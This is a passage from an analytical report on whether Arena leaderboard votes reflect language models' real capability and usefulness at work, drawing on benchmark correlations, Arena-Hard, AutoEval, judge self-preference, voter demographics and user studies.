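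In *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (March 2026), TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. It is a conflict in the ordinary sense, because Arena has a financial reason to keep its customers happy and a public duty to rank them fairly. That doesn't mean it has treated any of them unfairly.

Arena defends itself partly with promises. When it launched the paid service, it said it would evaluate every model by the same method with "no preferential treatment", keep the leaderboard free and rank public models regardless of any commercial interest. It also promised flexible pricing for non-profit organisations and developers of open-weight models. LMArena also appealed to self-interest when the project became a company, writing that neutrality and the community's trust would "always be essential"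 to its success. Developers would have little reason to pay for evaluations from a site that nobody believed.

That argument works best against crude favouritism, such as adding points to a customer's rating, and is weaker for the rules on private testing. Limiting variants or requiring every score to be published would annoy the developers that test most, and would also cost Arena revenue if they pay for those tests. Most visitors would never notice if Arena had no such rule.

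Arena allowed private testing before it had a paid service. It published its first rules in March 2024, 18 months before the paid service began, and Meta tested its 27 variants while the site was still a research project. Private testing therefore didn't begin with the business, though the business gives Arena a reason to continue it.

Arena's neutrality would be easier to check if it released more of its data. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena said that from July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' identities, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Under its current policy, Arena releases "a fraction" of its data.

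## Whether the ranking tracks capability

The fourth premise is that models near the top also do better when their work is checked against correct results. Arena's factuality leaderboard showed only a weak link between votes and accurate claims, but capability covers much more than getting facts right in a chat, and a model that gets a historical date wrong can still write excellent software.

### Why votes and capability should go together

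Because visitors write their own prompts, a high rating can't come from memorising the answers to a fixed test.

A more capable model should also win more often on prompts hard enough for its rival to fail. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics that visitors had raised. GPT-4 Turbo judged which answer was better. The last column converts each win rate into a lead in rating points.

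| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Programming a game in Python | 96.7% | 585 points |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% | 325 points |
| Database queries | 73.3% | 176 points |
| Writing poetry | 66.7% | 120 points |
| Basic Python | 65.0% | 108 points |
| Planning a trip | 58.3% | 58 points |
| Recommending films | 53.3% | 23 points |

With 30 prompts per topic, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. The difference between games and films is far too large to be chance. The judge came from the same family as GPT-4. This may have raised all of GPT-4's figures, but it wouldn't explain why they vary so much by topic.

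LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports the same pattern with prompts sorted by difficulty. A language model gave each prompt up to seven points for qualities such as complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The more points a prompt had, the more often GPT-4 beat Llama and Claude Sonnet beat the smaller Claude Haiku.

A model's rating averages over all these prompts, so it depends on how many hard ones visitors submit. In the 2024 data, the game-programming topic made up 0.2% of the prompts and poetry 1.1%.

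Ratings have also risen from one generation of models to the next. On Arena's list of 22 November 2026, Google's first Gemini Pro ranked 348th, Gemini 1.5 Pro 228th, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th, Gemini 3 Pro 24th and Gemini 4 Carbon first. Vicuna-13B, which led the first leaderboard in 2023, was 393rd out of 427. We'd expect this if votes followed capability, but developers have had three years to learn what voters like, which would also raise newer models' ratings.

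### Comparing the ranking with a capability index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For 33 models released between January 2025 and June 2026 that appear on both lists, the rank correlation between the index and Arena's November ranking is 0.80. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI gives each model one score, while Arena often rates a model's reasoning settings separately, in which case the calculation uses the highest-ranked setting.

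A correlation of 0.80 supports the premise well as a claim about broad order, but less well for models that are close together. Among the eleven of these models ranked highest on Arena, the correlation is 0.85, but it is 0.33 among the middle eleven and 0.13 among the lowest eleven. These figures are imprecise because the groups are small. Even the highest eleven range from 6th to 79th place, so they are weak evidence about the order of nearly equal models at the very top.

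Some of the disagreements between Arena and the index are large. GPT-5.2 scores 153.8 on the index and Claude Opus 4.1 scores 144.3, and their margins of error don't overlap. Yet Opus 4.1 ranks 86th on Arena and GPT-5.2 ranks 108th. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about two points more than GPT-5.2 on the index and ranks 7th on Arena. Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, also rank above both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's score for a slightly earlier GPT-4o is 129.3, more than 20 points below GPT-5. Voters either valued something in the older models that the benchmarks don't test, or had little use for the newer models' improvements.

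A high correlation can also hide mistakes among the top models, which are the ones a buyer is likely to be comparing. If a test ranked 20 models in the same order as Arena but reversed the top five, its rank correlation with Arena would still be 0.97, even though it would put Arena's fifth-best model first. The correlation stays high because the two rankings agree on the 15 weaker models, which are easy to rank.

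In 2024, LMSYS compared Arena's rankings with those from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with a language model as the judge. Across 20 models, from Llama-2-70b to GPT-4 Turbo, the two had a rank correlation of 0.91. LMSYS then applied a stricter measure to the pairs of models that Arena could separate with confidence. A test gained a point if it confidently ranked a pair in the same order as Arena, lost a point if it confidently ranked them in the opposite order, and got nothing if it couldn't separate them. MT-bench scored only 26.1% of the possible points, mostly because its margins of error were too wide to separate many of the models.

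### A two-point gap in September 2026

At the top of the ranking, models released months apart can have almost the same rating. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first on the text leaderboard in early September with 1507 points and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505. The tenth-placed model had 1492, so the leader had only about a 52% chance of beating it in a battle.

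| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Arena rating, all prompts | 1505 ± 4 | 1507 ± 5 |
| Arena rating, coding prompts | 1552 ± 6 | 1551 ± 8 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, with margin of error | 155.6 (152.3 to 163.1) | 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2) |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $5 and $25 | $10 and $50 |

More votes would not have revealed a large gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Fable 5 already had about 27,000 votes and Opus 4.6 had 72,000, enough to put the real difference between a 4-point lead for Opus and an 8-point lead for Fable. Within that range, Fable 5 would win 49% to 51% of their battles. The two models were also one point apart in July, when Fable 5 had only about 7,000 votes, according to IT之家.

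On the index, Fable 5 leads by 5.4 points. The margins of error overlap, so the benchmarks make it likely, but don't prove, that Fable 5 is more capable. Opus 4.6 leads its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by a similar 5.9 points, and in that case the ranking did separate the two models, placing them 7th and 47th in November.

One possible reason for the tie is that most prompts are too easy to separate the two models. Suppose that only one prompt in ten is hard enough to show a difference, and that the better model wins 60% of battles on those prompts. If the models split the other battles evenly, the better one wins 51% overall and leads by 7 rating points, which is within the uncertainty in Fable 5's rating.

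If this were the whole explanation, harder prompts should produce wider gaps between models, but Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 are again one point apart on coding prompts. A coding question in a chat can still be simple, though. Arena also has a separate web-development leaderboard, where people vote on websites and apps that the models have built. Its top ten covered 172 points that week, compared with 15 for chat. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5 there by 168 points, enough to win 72% of their battles. Arena added GPT-6 Astra to the text leaderboard on 11 September, and in late November it was outside the top fifteen, at least 11 points behind Fable 5. So blind votes can separate very strong models when the task is hard enough.

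Fable 5's chat answers may also be better in ways that voters miss. In the example above, if people recognized the better answer to a hard prompt only half the time and otherwise chose at random, the lead would shrink from 7 points to 3 or 4. The spread on the web-development leaderboard doesn't rule this out, because a broken button is much easier to notice than a subtle mistake in a tax calculation.

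The tie may also be accurate. If a visitor wants a polite letter or an explanation of photosynthesis, both models may write something as good as the visitor could want, so Fable 5's extra capability makes no difference. For such requests, a buyer could rely on the ranking, and paying twice as much per token would be a waste.

The contrast with web development suggests that the type of task accounts for much of the compression, because the prompts are too easy or both answers are good enough. These explanations are hard to separate, since an easy prompt is nearly the same thing as one that both models answer well enough. Easy prompts test capability poorly, but they may still be a fair sample of what people want. How much voters miss is a separate question, and answering it would require experts with time to check the answers in battles between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

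### The top of the ranking in late November

Google's models had taken the lead by the end of November. In the ranking for 23 to 29 November, IT之家 lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527, Gemini 4 Argon at 1520, and Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both at 1512. A week earlier, the top ten had spanned 26 points. That is still a narrow range on a leaderboard where useful small models score more than 200 points below the top.

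Carbon leads Fable 5 by 23 points, about twice the margin of error. Chat votes therefore haven't hit a ceiling, and voters can still tell some leading models apart, even though Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are tied.

It is less clear whether Carbon leads because it is more capable. ARC Prize's *Results* reports scores on puzzles with checked solutions, where Carbon nearly ties with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. Carbon solved 94.2% of ARC-AGI-2 and Fable 5.2 solved 93.8%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 99.1% and 97.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 beat both models on both tests, with 95.8% and 100%. These tests also compress the differences between models, because the scores of models that solve nearly every puzzle can't differ much.

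Models rank differently on tasks that give them more room to show capability. IT之家's table for 16 to 22 November gives Fable 5.2 a chat rating of 1503 ± 9, level with the nine-month-old Opus 4.6 and 24 points behind Carbon. On the web-development leaderboard, Fable 5.2 came first, 55 points ahead of Carbon. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon was second for chat but eleventh on Arena's index of agents at work.

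Arena can also rank two models from the same developer in the opposite order from benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 158.3 on the Epoch index, nearly three points more than Opus 4.6, though their margins of error overlap. In late November, Opus 4.8 ranked 30th on Arena with 1482 points, about 20 points below Opus 4.6. A company that used the chat ranking to choose between them would probably pick the less capable model.

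### Arena-Hard

Collecting thousands of votes takes days, so developers have looked for automatic substitutes. LMSYS built one of the first, Arena-Hard, in April 2024. A program sorted 200,000 prompts from the site into more than 4,000 topics, and language models then scored the prompts on the seven qualities described above. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose prompts averaged at least six points and drew two prompts from each, for a test of 500 prompts.

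Each model answers all 500 prompts, and a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares its answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The judge can rate one answer better or much better than the other, or the two about equal. It sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, because judges may favour whichever answer comes first. The Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score. The procedure cost about $25 per model.

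On LMSYS's stricter measure of agreement with Arena, Arena-Hard scored 89.1% and MT-bench scored 26.1% for the same 20 models. That made Arena-Hard a cheap way to estimate how a model would do with Arena's voters. LMSYS treated Arena's ratings as correct and measured how well each benchmark matched them, so the result is no evidence about whether the ratings are right.

In a small experiment, LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus. The extra detail may have made some answers more helpful, but the model was no more capable, because the instruction didn't change what it knew.

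### AutoEval

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which replaces the human voter with a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes to score answers. To rate a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts from recent battles and has the new model answer them. The reward model scores each new answer and the original opponent's, and AutoEval converts the gap between the scores into a probability that a person would have preferred the new one. Arena counts these probabilities as votes, adds them to the human votes on other models, and calculates ratings as usual. A new model can have a rating in under an hour.

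Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applying it to models released later. The rank correlation between AutoEval's scores and the later human ratings was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the one people rated higher over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always did. When the gap was below 5 points, neither AutoEval nor the human votes could separate the models.

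This is strong evidence that votes are predictable. It also counts against the idea that voters mostly click at random, since nobody could forecast random clicks on new models this well. But it is not evidence that votes measure capability. If every visitor chose the longer answer, a program that counted words would predict the ranking perfectly, but neither the votes nor the program would show which model could do arithmetic. A reward model learns whatever voters reward, including their mistakes. If they usually prefer the payroll formula with the friendly explanation and the hidden error, an accurate reward model will give that formula the higher score.

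Two details in Arena's account suggest that its reward model predicts taste as well as quality. The model was 8% to 10% more accurate at predicting votes than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models acting as judges. Arena explains that when strong models answer hard prompts, often neither answer is clearly better in every respect, and training on votes helps the reward model learn which respects people care about. Arena also has to keep retraining it because people's preferences change, unlike the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

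Arena recommends using AutoEval to narrow a large pool of candidates before a full test with people, and it is useful for that. But this could also worsen the selection problem with private variants. A developer with an accurate reward model could try hundreds of versions without collecting a vote and submit only the one most likely to please voters. Unlike a gain from luck, this gain would persist when people voted.

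### Language models as judges

Companies that can't train a reward model often ask an ordinary language model to choose between two answers. Chiang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on the battles that their experts, who were graduate students, had fact-checked. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 76% to 81% of those battles, about as often as the crowd did.

However, a language model acting as a judge may favour answers from its own family. LMSYS ran Arena-Hard with two judges and got noticeably different results. The figures below are win rates against the early version of GPT-4.

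| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9% | 30.6% |
| Yi-34B | 23.1% | 46.6% |

Claude models scored 11 to 17 points higher when Claude was the judge. Part of that gain came from leniency, since Yi-34B, from an unrelated company, gained even more, and Claude still ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself. LMSYS reviewed the disagreements and found that Claude often missed small errors or did not penalize them, while GPT-4 Turbo heavily penalized mistakes that led to a wrong result.

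Agreement with Arena's ranking was 89.1% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge but 66.7% with Claude, which suggests that Claude favoured its own family more than voters did. The result also slightly supports the fourth premise, because GPT-4 Turbo punished errors more severely and its ranking was closer to the voters'. The two judges differed in other ways too, so strictness may not be the reason.

GPT-4 did not show the same favouritism in the battles that Chiang and colleagues studied. It chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama-2-13B 78.8% of the time, less often than the voters or the students did. When the opponent was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also comes from OpenAI, GPT-4 chose GPT-4 Turbo 3 percentage points more often than the voters did, but less often than the students did. Self-preference therefore seems to vary with the judge and the models being compared. A company that uses a language model to compare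 candidates on its own prompts can reduce the risk of self-preference by choosing a judge from a developer with no model among the candidates, and by having staff check a sample of the verdicts.

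## Who votes and what they ask, compared with people at work

The fifth premise is that results from chat comparisons also hold at work. For this to be true, the voters, their prompts and the conditions in which they judge answers have to be similar enough to those in an office that the same model comes out ahead, though voters don't have to be a perfect sample of employees.

### Arena's voters

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest language models, and warned that this could bias the results. Arena's audience is far larger now and can't consist only of enthusiasts. But the votes it has released since 2025 don't include anyone's age or occupation, so outsiders have to infer what they can about voters from the prompts.

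The prompts suggest that people who write software or work with AI are still heavily represented. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of prompts between April and July 2025 were about software or AI. Visitors also asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", a well-known trick question. People who ask it already know the answer and are testing the model.

### Platforms that choose or know their voters

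Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and paid them £9 an hour. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three exchanges. The median conversation had six exchanges, while Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3. After the conversation, participants chose an overall winner or a tie, and did the same for four qualities, such as how well each model had performed the task.

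Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to give each language model a general strength and a separate adjustment for each group of voters. They averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in the census. A model that appeals mainly to young people therefore doesn't rank higher just because young people cast most of the votes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models in Prolific's study, with a 95.6% probability of being the true leader. It was also the strongest model in the 2025 Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has an interest in showing that self-selected voters rank models wrongly, but its participants and the Arena voters put the same model first.

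They might not agree about other models, because age made a considerable difference within HUMAINE. On average, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so chance probably explains some of these differences. But the ethnic and political groups were about as large, so chance doesn't easily explain why age mattered roughly twice as much.

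HUMAINE also shows how often people choose a winner for reasons other than task performance. Voters aged 18 to 34 declared a tie on task performance in 32% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 9.7%. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall despite rating the two equal on the task. Among people aged 55 and over, the figure was at least 26%. Voters may have liked one model's tone or found it easier to talk to. Those qualities matter at work too, but perhaps less for tasks such as accounting than for casual conversation.

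Voters on SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, are the company's own contributors, who get free access to leading models for work and personal use. Voting is voluntary and unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). In September 2025, Scale AI reported that 58% of its users were between 18 and 34, 89% had at least some college education and about a third lived in Asia. People with fewer than 20 votes each accounted for 95% of the comparisons, so a few frequent voters don't dominate the results.

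In Showdown's first ranking, GPT-5 Chat came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro was seventh by score, 53 points behind. But before Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first there too. It wrote some of the longest answers, and the adjustment for length lowered its rank. So three groups of voters, each chosen differently, preferred the same model when nobody corrected for style. At least for first place in 2025, the choice of adjustment seems to have mattered more than who voted.

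In November 2025, Scale AI reported that Showdown's users consistently ranked GPT-5 well below other models. GPT-5 also ranks below the older GPT-4o on Arena.

The French government runs its own voting site, compar:IA, mainly to collect data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of its data in French. Visitors don't need an account and give no personal details. This makes the site easy to use in a classroom, but Termignon and colleagues can't weight the votes by age or profession as HUMAINE does. They expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national course in digital skills, so its ranking may increasingly reflect students' preferences. They recommend treating the ranking as indicative, not as a formal benchmark.

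### Professionals and everyone else

Scale AI also has its users' résumés, which Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* to sort the people behind 583,043 prompts into 12 professional groups. They found that most questions about a profession come from people outside it.

| Subject of the prompt | Share written by people in the profession |
|---|---|
| All technology questions | 30.4% |
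| Managing large-scale computing infrastructure | 50.0% |
| All health questions | 11.0% |
| Surgery and recovery from it | 23.8% |
| Exercise and fitness | 2.7% |
| All legal and policy questions | 3.7% |
| Drafting court documents | 16.6% |
| Visas and citizenship | 1.5% |

Arena publishes separate rankings for expert prompts and for several occupational fields, such as medicine and law. These are more relevant to a hospital or a law firm than the overall ranking, but the field describes the prompt, not the voter's occupation. If Arena's crowd resembled Scale AI's, health professionals would have written about one in nine of its health prompts, and lawyers about one in 27 of its legal ones. Most votes in the legal ranking would then come from people asking about their own problems, such as visas, disputes with landlords and parking fines.

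Professionals also ask harder questions about their own subjects. Gu and colleagues classified 61% of medical professionals' health prompts and 51% of lawyers' legal prompts as highly difficult, meaning that a correct answer takes an advanced degree. Most prompts on Showdown take no more than a school or undergraduate education to answer.

Gu and colleagues used 108,176 battles to test whether people in different professions also prefer different models. They compared a formula with one set of ratings for everybody against one with separate ratings for each profession. The second formula fitted the votes better, with a test statistic of 393. Chance alone would produce about 209, so the difference is real. It persisted, with a statistic of 305, when they accounted for the prompt's topic, so a lawyer and a plumber may prefer different models even when they ask about the same subject.

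The effect is small on average but can be larger for particular models. By a rough calculation, a statistic of 393 from that many battles means that knowing the voter's profession typically changes a model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. But in 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models much higher than other people did. An engineering team that relied on the general public's votes about code could overlook the models that other engineers prefer.

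### What people ask

In Arena's data up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, and the average prompt was 95 tokens, or roughly 70 words. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which accounted for only about 1% of prompts. They took this variety as a sign that the prompts covered a wide range of uses, but it doesn't show that those uses appear in the same proportions as they do at work.

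Arena's prompts have since become more multilingual, and some are now longer and harder. The table compares the latest published breakdown of Arena's prompts by topic with breakdowns of prompts from other sources. Each source uses its own categories, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Source of the prompts | Main or most relevant groups |
|---|---|
| Arena, April to July 2025 | Software and AI, about 30% |
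| Showdown, all users | Coding 12.4%, reasoning 4.0%, most others conversational |
| HUMAINE | Seeking information 71.5%, personal advice 10.5%, technical help 2.4% |
| compar:IA | Science and technology 17.7%, education 14.3%, business 10.1% of topic labels |
| Software engineers using Scale AI's application | Solving technology problems, about 55% |
| ChatGPT conversations for work in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | Writing 28% to 42%, writing and technical help together 45% to 50% |

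HUMAINE has the most carefully balanced voters, but its prompts are probably the least like office work. Prolific paid people to talk to a chatbot about anything they liked, and they asked about their health, sport and cooking. Almost nobody asked for help with a work task such as a project plan.

Software makes up 30% of Arena's mix, which may be too much for an ordinary office and considerably too little for a software company. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) implies that technical help makes up at most about 22% of work conversations with ChatGPT in any of the four countries.

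Even if a leaderboard perfectly reflected real-world chatbot use, most of the conversations behind it would not be about work. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, work accounts for 18.5% of conversations in its Indian sample, compared with 27% worldwide in earlier research. Personal use accounts for 55% to 64% in the four countries studied, and the rest is mostly coursework.

Public records of chatbot use also have gaps. The figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) cover only free accounts and personal subscriptions, not the company's products for businesses and schools or its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI says the figures therefore understate use at work. A buyer choosing a model for a company account would learn little from them about how other companies use theirs.

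### What a vote leaves out

At the office, the payroll clerk who asked for an overtime formula might give the model last month's pay records and the company's overtime policy, and continue a conversation from the day before. None of that is likely to appear in an Arena battle. Arena's founders required voters to agree that their conversations could be made public.

Termignon and colleagues think the prospect of publication also makes compar:IA users reluctant to submit confidential or regulated material. They report that few conversations there concern law, healthcare, internal administration or business decisions. Users therefore leave out whole tasks as well as attached files.

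Showdown preserves one part of the context, the earlier conversation, because it interrupts conversations people were already having. A user who has spent ten minutes explaining a problem can judge whether the next answer uses the explanation. But one of the two competing models wrote the earlier answers, which might help or hurt that model, so Scale AI estimates the effect separately in its formula.

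Votes also mostly leave out price and waiting time. Visitors pay nothing for either answer, so an expensive model has no disadvantage. They wait for only a few answers, whereas an employee might wait for fifty in a day. Showdown's users preferred slower answers, but a busy customer service team would be unlikely to share that preference. compar:IA also tries to exclude models that use tools or the internet, although a model that can search the company's files or run a calculation may be far more useful at work than a better writer that can't.

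Above all, Arena voters don't have to live with the mistakes they miss, whereas someone at work may send a wrong tax calculation to the tax office. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 battles about mathematical problems with definite answers, using two language models to check which answers were correct. In the 23% of battles where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Many of their mistakes involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts and taxes.

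### Results from an API and from a chat product

Employees may also use a model through its chat website, while testers generally use its programming interface, or API. Wang and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy on the websites when they tested seven systems on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They sent each prompt by both routes within seconds and repeated it five times. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search and other tools.

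Models sometimes ranked in a different order through the API than on the website, which matters to a buyer choosing between them. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost on the website, by 90.8% to 93.9%. Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and website results averaged only 0.52.

That average makes the problem look worse than it is for models whose scores are far apart. On a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11, because tiny changes could reorder them. On a test of factual reliability where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

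Wang and colleagues then tried to make the APIs behave like the websites. They added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions companies give their chatbots, and changed the settings for randomness and reasoning. With the hidden instructions, the API's answers varied between attempts about as much as the website's. But the average gap in accuracy between the two, regardless of which did better, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Copying a chat product's known instructions and settings therefore isn't enough to reproduce it.

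The companies don't reveal whether their websites and APIs use exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from different versions. Wang and colleagues also used benchmark questions and no human votes, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer a different model on the websites. Still, it gives a company whose staff will use ChatGPT or Claude directly a reason to test the products themselves. The gap matters less to a company that builds its own software on an API.

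Termignon and colleagues had a similar problem on compar:IA, where they at first gave open-weight models no standing instructions, while proprietary models usually came with some. One model, Chocolatine, needed custom instructions to perform comparably with the rest. A model can therefore get different ratings on two platforms if its standing instructions differ, even if the voters and prompts are the same.

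### Reweighting votes to match a workplace

A company can correct some of the mismatch in content by counting certain votes more than others. It first sorts its own prompts by task, then gives each vote on the platform a weight:

weight = task's share of the company's prompts / task's share of the platform's prompts

Suppose coding makes up 30% of the platform's prompts but 60% of the company's, and model A is better than model B at coding but worse at everything else.

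| Task | Share on platform | Share at company | Weight of each vote | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 60% | 2.00 | 60% |
| Everything else | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 45% |

On the platform, A wins 49.5% of the battles and trails by about 3 rating points. With the company's weights, A wins 54% and leads by 28 points. Jung and colleagues' tool lets people set such weights. A company without its own records could start from published data, such as the downloadable data on individuals and businesses behind OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

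In Showdown, Scale AI compared Claude models that reason at length before answering with the same models answering directly. The extra reasoning helped on hard prompts but had little effect on easier ones, and hard prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking. A research laboratory that gave hard prompts more weight might well choose the reasoning version, even though it is slower.

Reweighting makes the ratings less precise, because they depend more heavily on fewer votes. In the example above, 1,000 weighted votes are as informative as about 700 ordinary ones. For a law firm that spends half its time on a task that makes up 1% of the platform's prompts, 1,000 weighted votes would be as informative as about 40.

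Relying on votes by category also assumes that the votes in a category resemble the company's own work. An Arena visitor who wants a simple game and an engineer who manages a bank's servers both ask about software, but they may need different models. The topic also doesn't show whether someone was working. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that 97% of conversations about technical help were for work, as were 71% of those about writing and 64% of those in which people sought information. A company could use narrower categories, or count only votes from people in the right profession, but each restriction leaves fewer votes.

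Reweighting votes cannot correct for the difference in context between the platform and work, because it only changes how much existing votes count. If nobody on the platform has judged an answer based on a company's own contracts, there are no such votes to weight more heavily. Giving tax questions extra weight would also give extra weight to votes from people who missed errors in the answers.

Termignon and colleagues propose separate voting sites for professional fields, with selected participants, explicit consent and restricted access. People could then compare models on material they would never publish, such as a payroll team's real pay records. These sites would have the documents and expert voters that public leaderboards lack, but members would still vote for the answer they preferred.

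## Whether people's preferences predict how well they work with a model

Even if payroll specialists compared models on real pay records, their votes would not show whether the preferred model leads to better payrolls. Researchers have to measure preferences and results together to learn that. Few have done so, and some of the most relevant studies used models that are now old.

### The ideal experiment

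Ideally, several hundred payroll clerks would each prepare two comparable payrolls, one with model A and one with model B, in random order and without seeing the models' names. The clerks would vote after the first pair of answers, as on Arena, and again after finishing both payrolls. An accountant who didn't know which model was used for each payroll would count the errors, and software would record how long each payroll took.

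The results would show whether the model with more votes also led to better payrolls on average, and whether each clerk voted for the model that had helped them more. A ranking can be right on average even if many clerks vote for the model that helped them less. Suppose model A leads to the better payroll for 60% of clerks and gets 60% of the votes, but the clerks' votes are unrelated to their own results. Then only 52% of clerks vote for the model that helped them more. The ranking is still right, which is enough for a company choosing one model for everybody.

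### Programmers' preferences and speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close to this design. In the study, 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. A control group of 39 worked without a model, and everyone else had one of seven models, either as a chat assistant or as autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. Hidden tests determined whether each solution worked. The researchers added the newest model, GPT-4o, later and did not randomly assign programmers to it.

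The researchers measured preference by how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and by a rating of the model's helpfulness. The control group averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Models | Time per task, compared with no model | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
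| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but liked it less. This may be because, as many commented, its autocomplete ignored the rest of their code, and because its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others.

Mozannar and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that preferences did not correlate with performance. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so the conclusion depends on the order of the two CodeLlama models, and the difference between their acceptance rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). With about 30 people per group, a difference in average time between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 77 seconds. Detecting an 8% difference reliably would take about 450 people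 per model. Each programmer also used only one model, so nobody compared two models as voters do in a battle.

### Votes inside the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved the blind vote into programmers' own work. Its extension for a popular code editor shows completions from two unnamed models, one above the other. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke, and it goes straight into their file. Unlike on a chat site, a careless choice can therefore leave the voter with worse code in their own work. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. They voted about once for every 390 suggestions.

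The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one. Its correlations with three fixed coding benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. With at most ten models to compare, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be clearly above chance, so even the 0.62 correlation is uncertain.

The rankings may differ because people brought different tasks to the editor and to Chatbot Arena. Every request in the editor included surrounding code, and most required the model to fill a gap in the middle of it. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts contained any code, and 2.6% required the model to fill a gap.

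Chat models were bad at filling gaps in code until Chi and colleagues had them repeat a little of the code on either side of the gap, then used a program to remove the repeated code. On a gap-filling test, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. A model's usefulness to programmers therefore depends partly on the design of the tool around it.

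Copilot Arena suggests that people's preferences may change when they vote during their work, but it doesn't show that they pick better code. The median voter decided in seven seconds, and the ranking doesn't depend on whether the code worked later.

### Felt and measured speed

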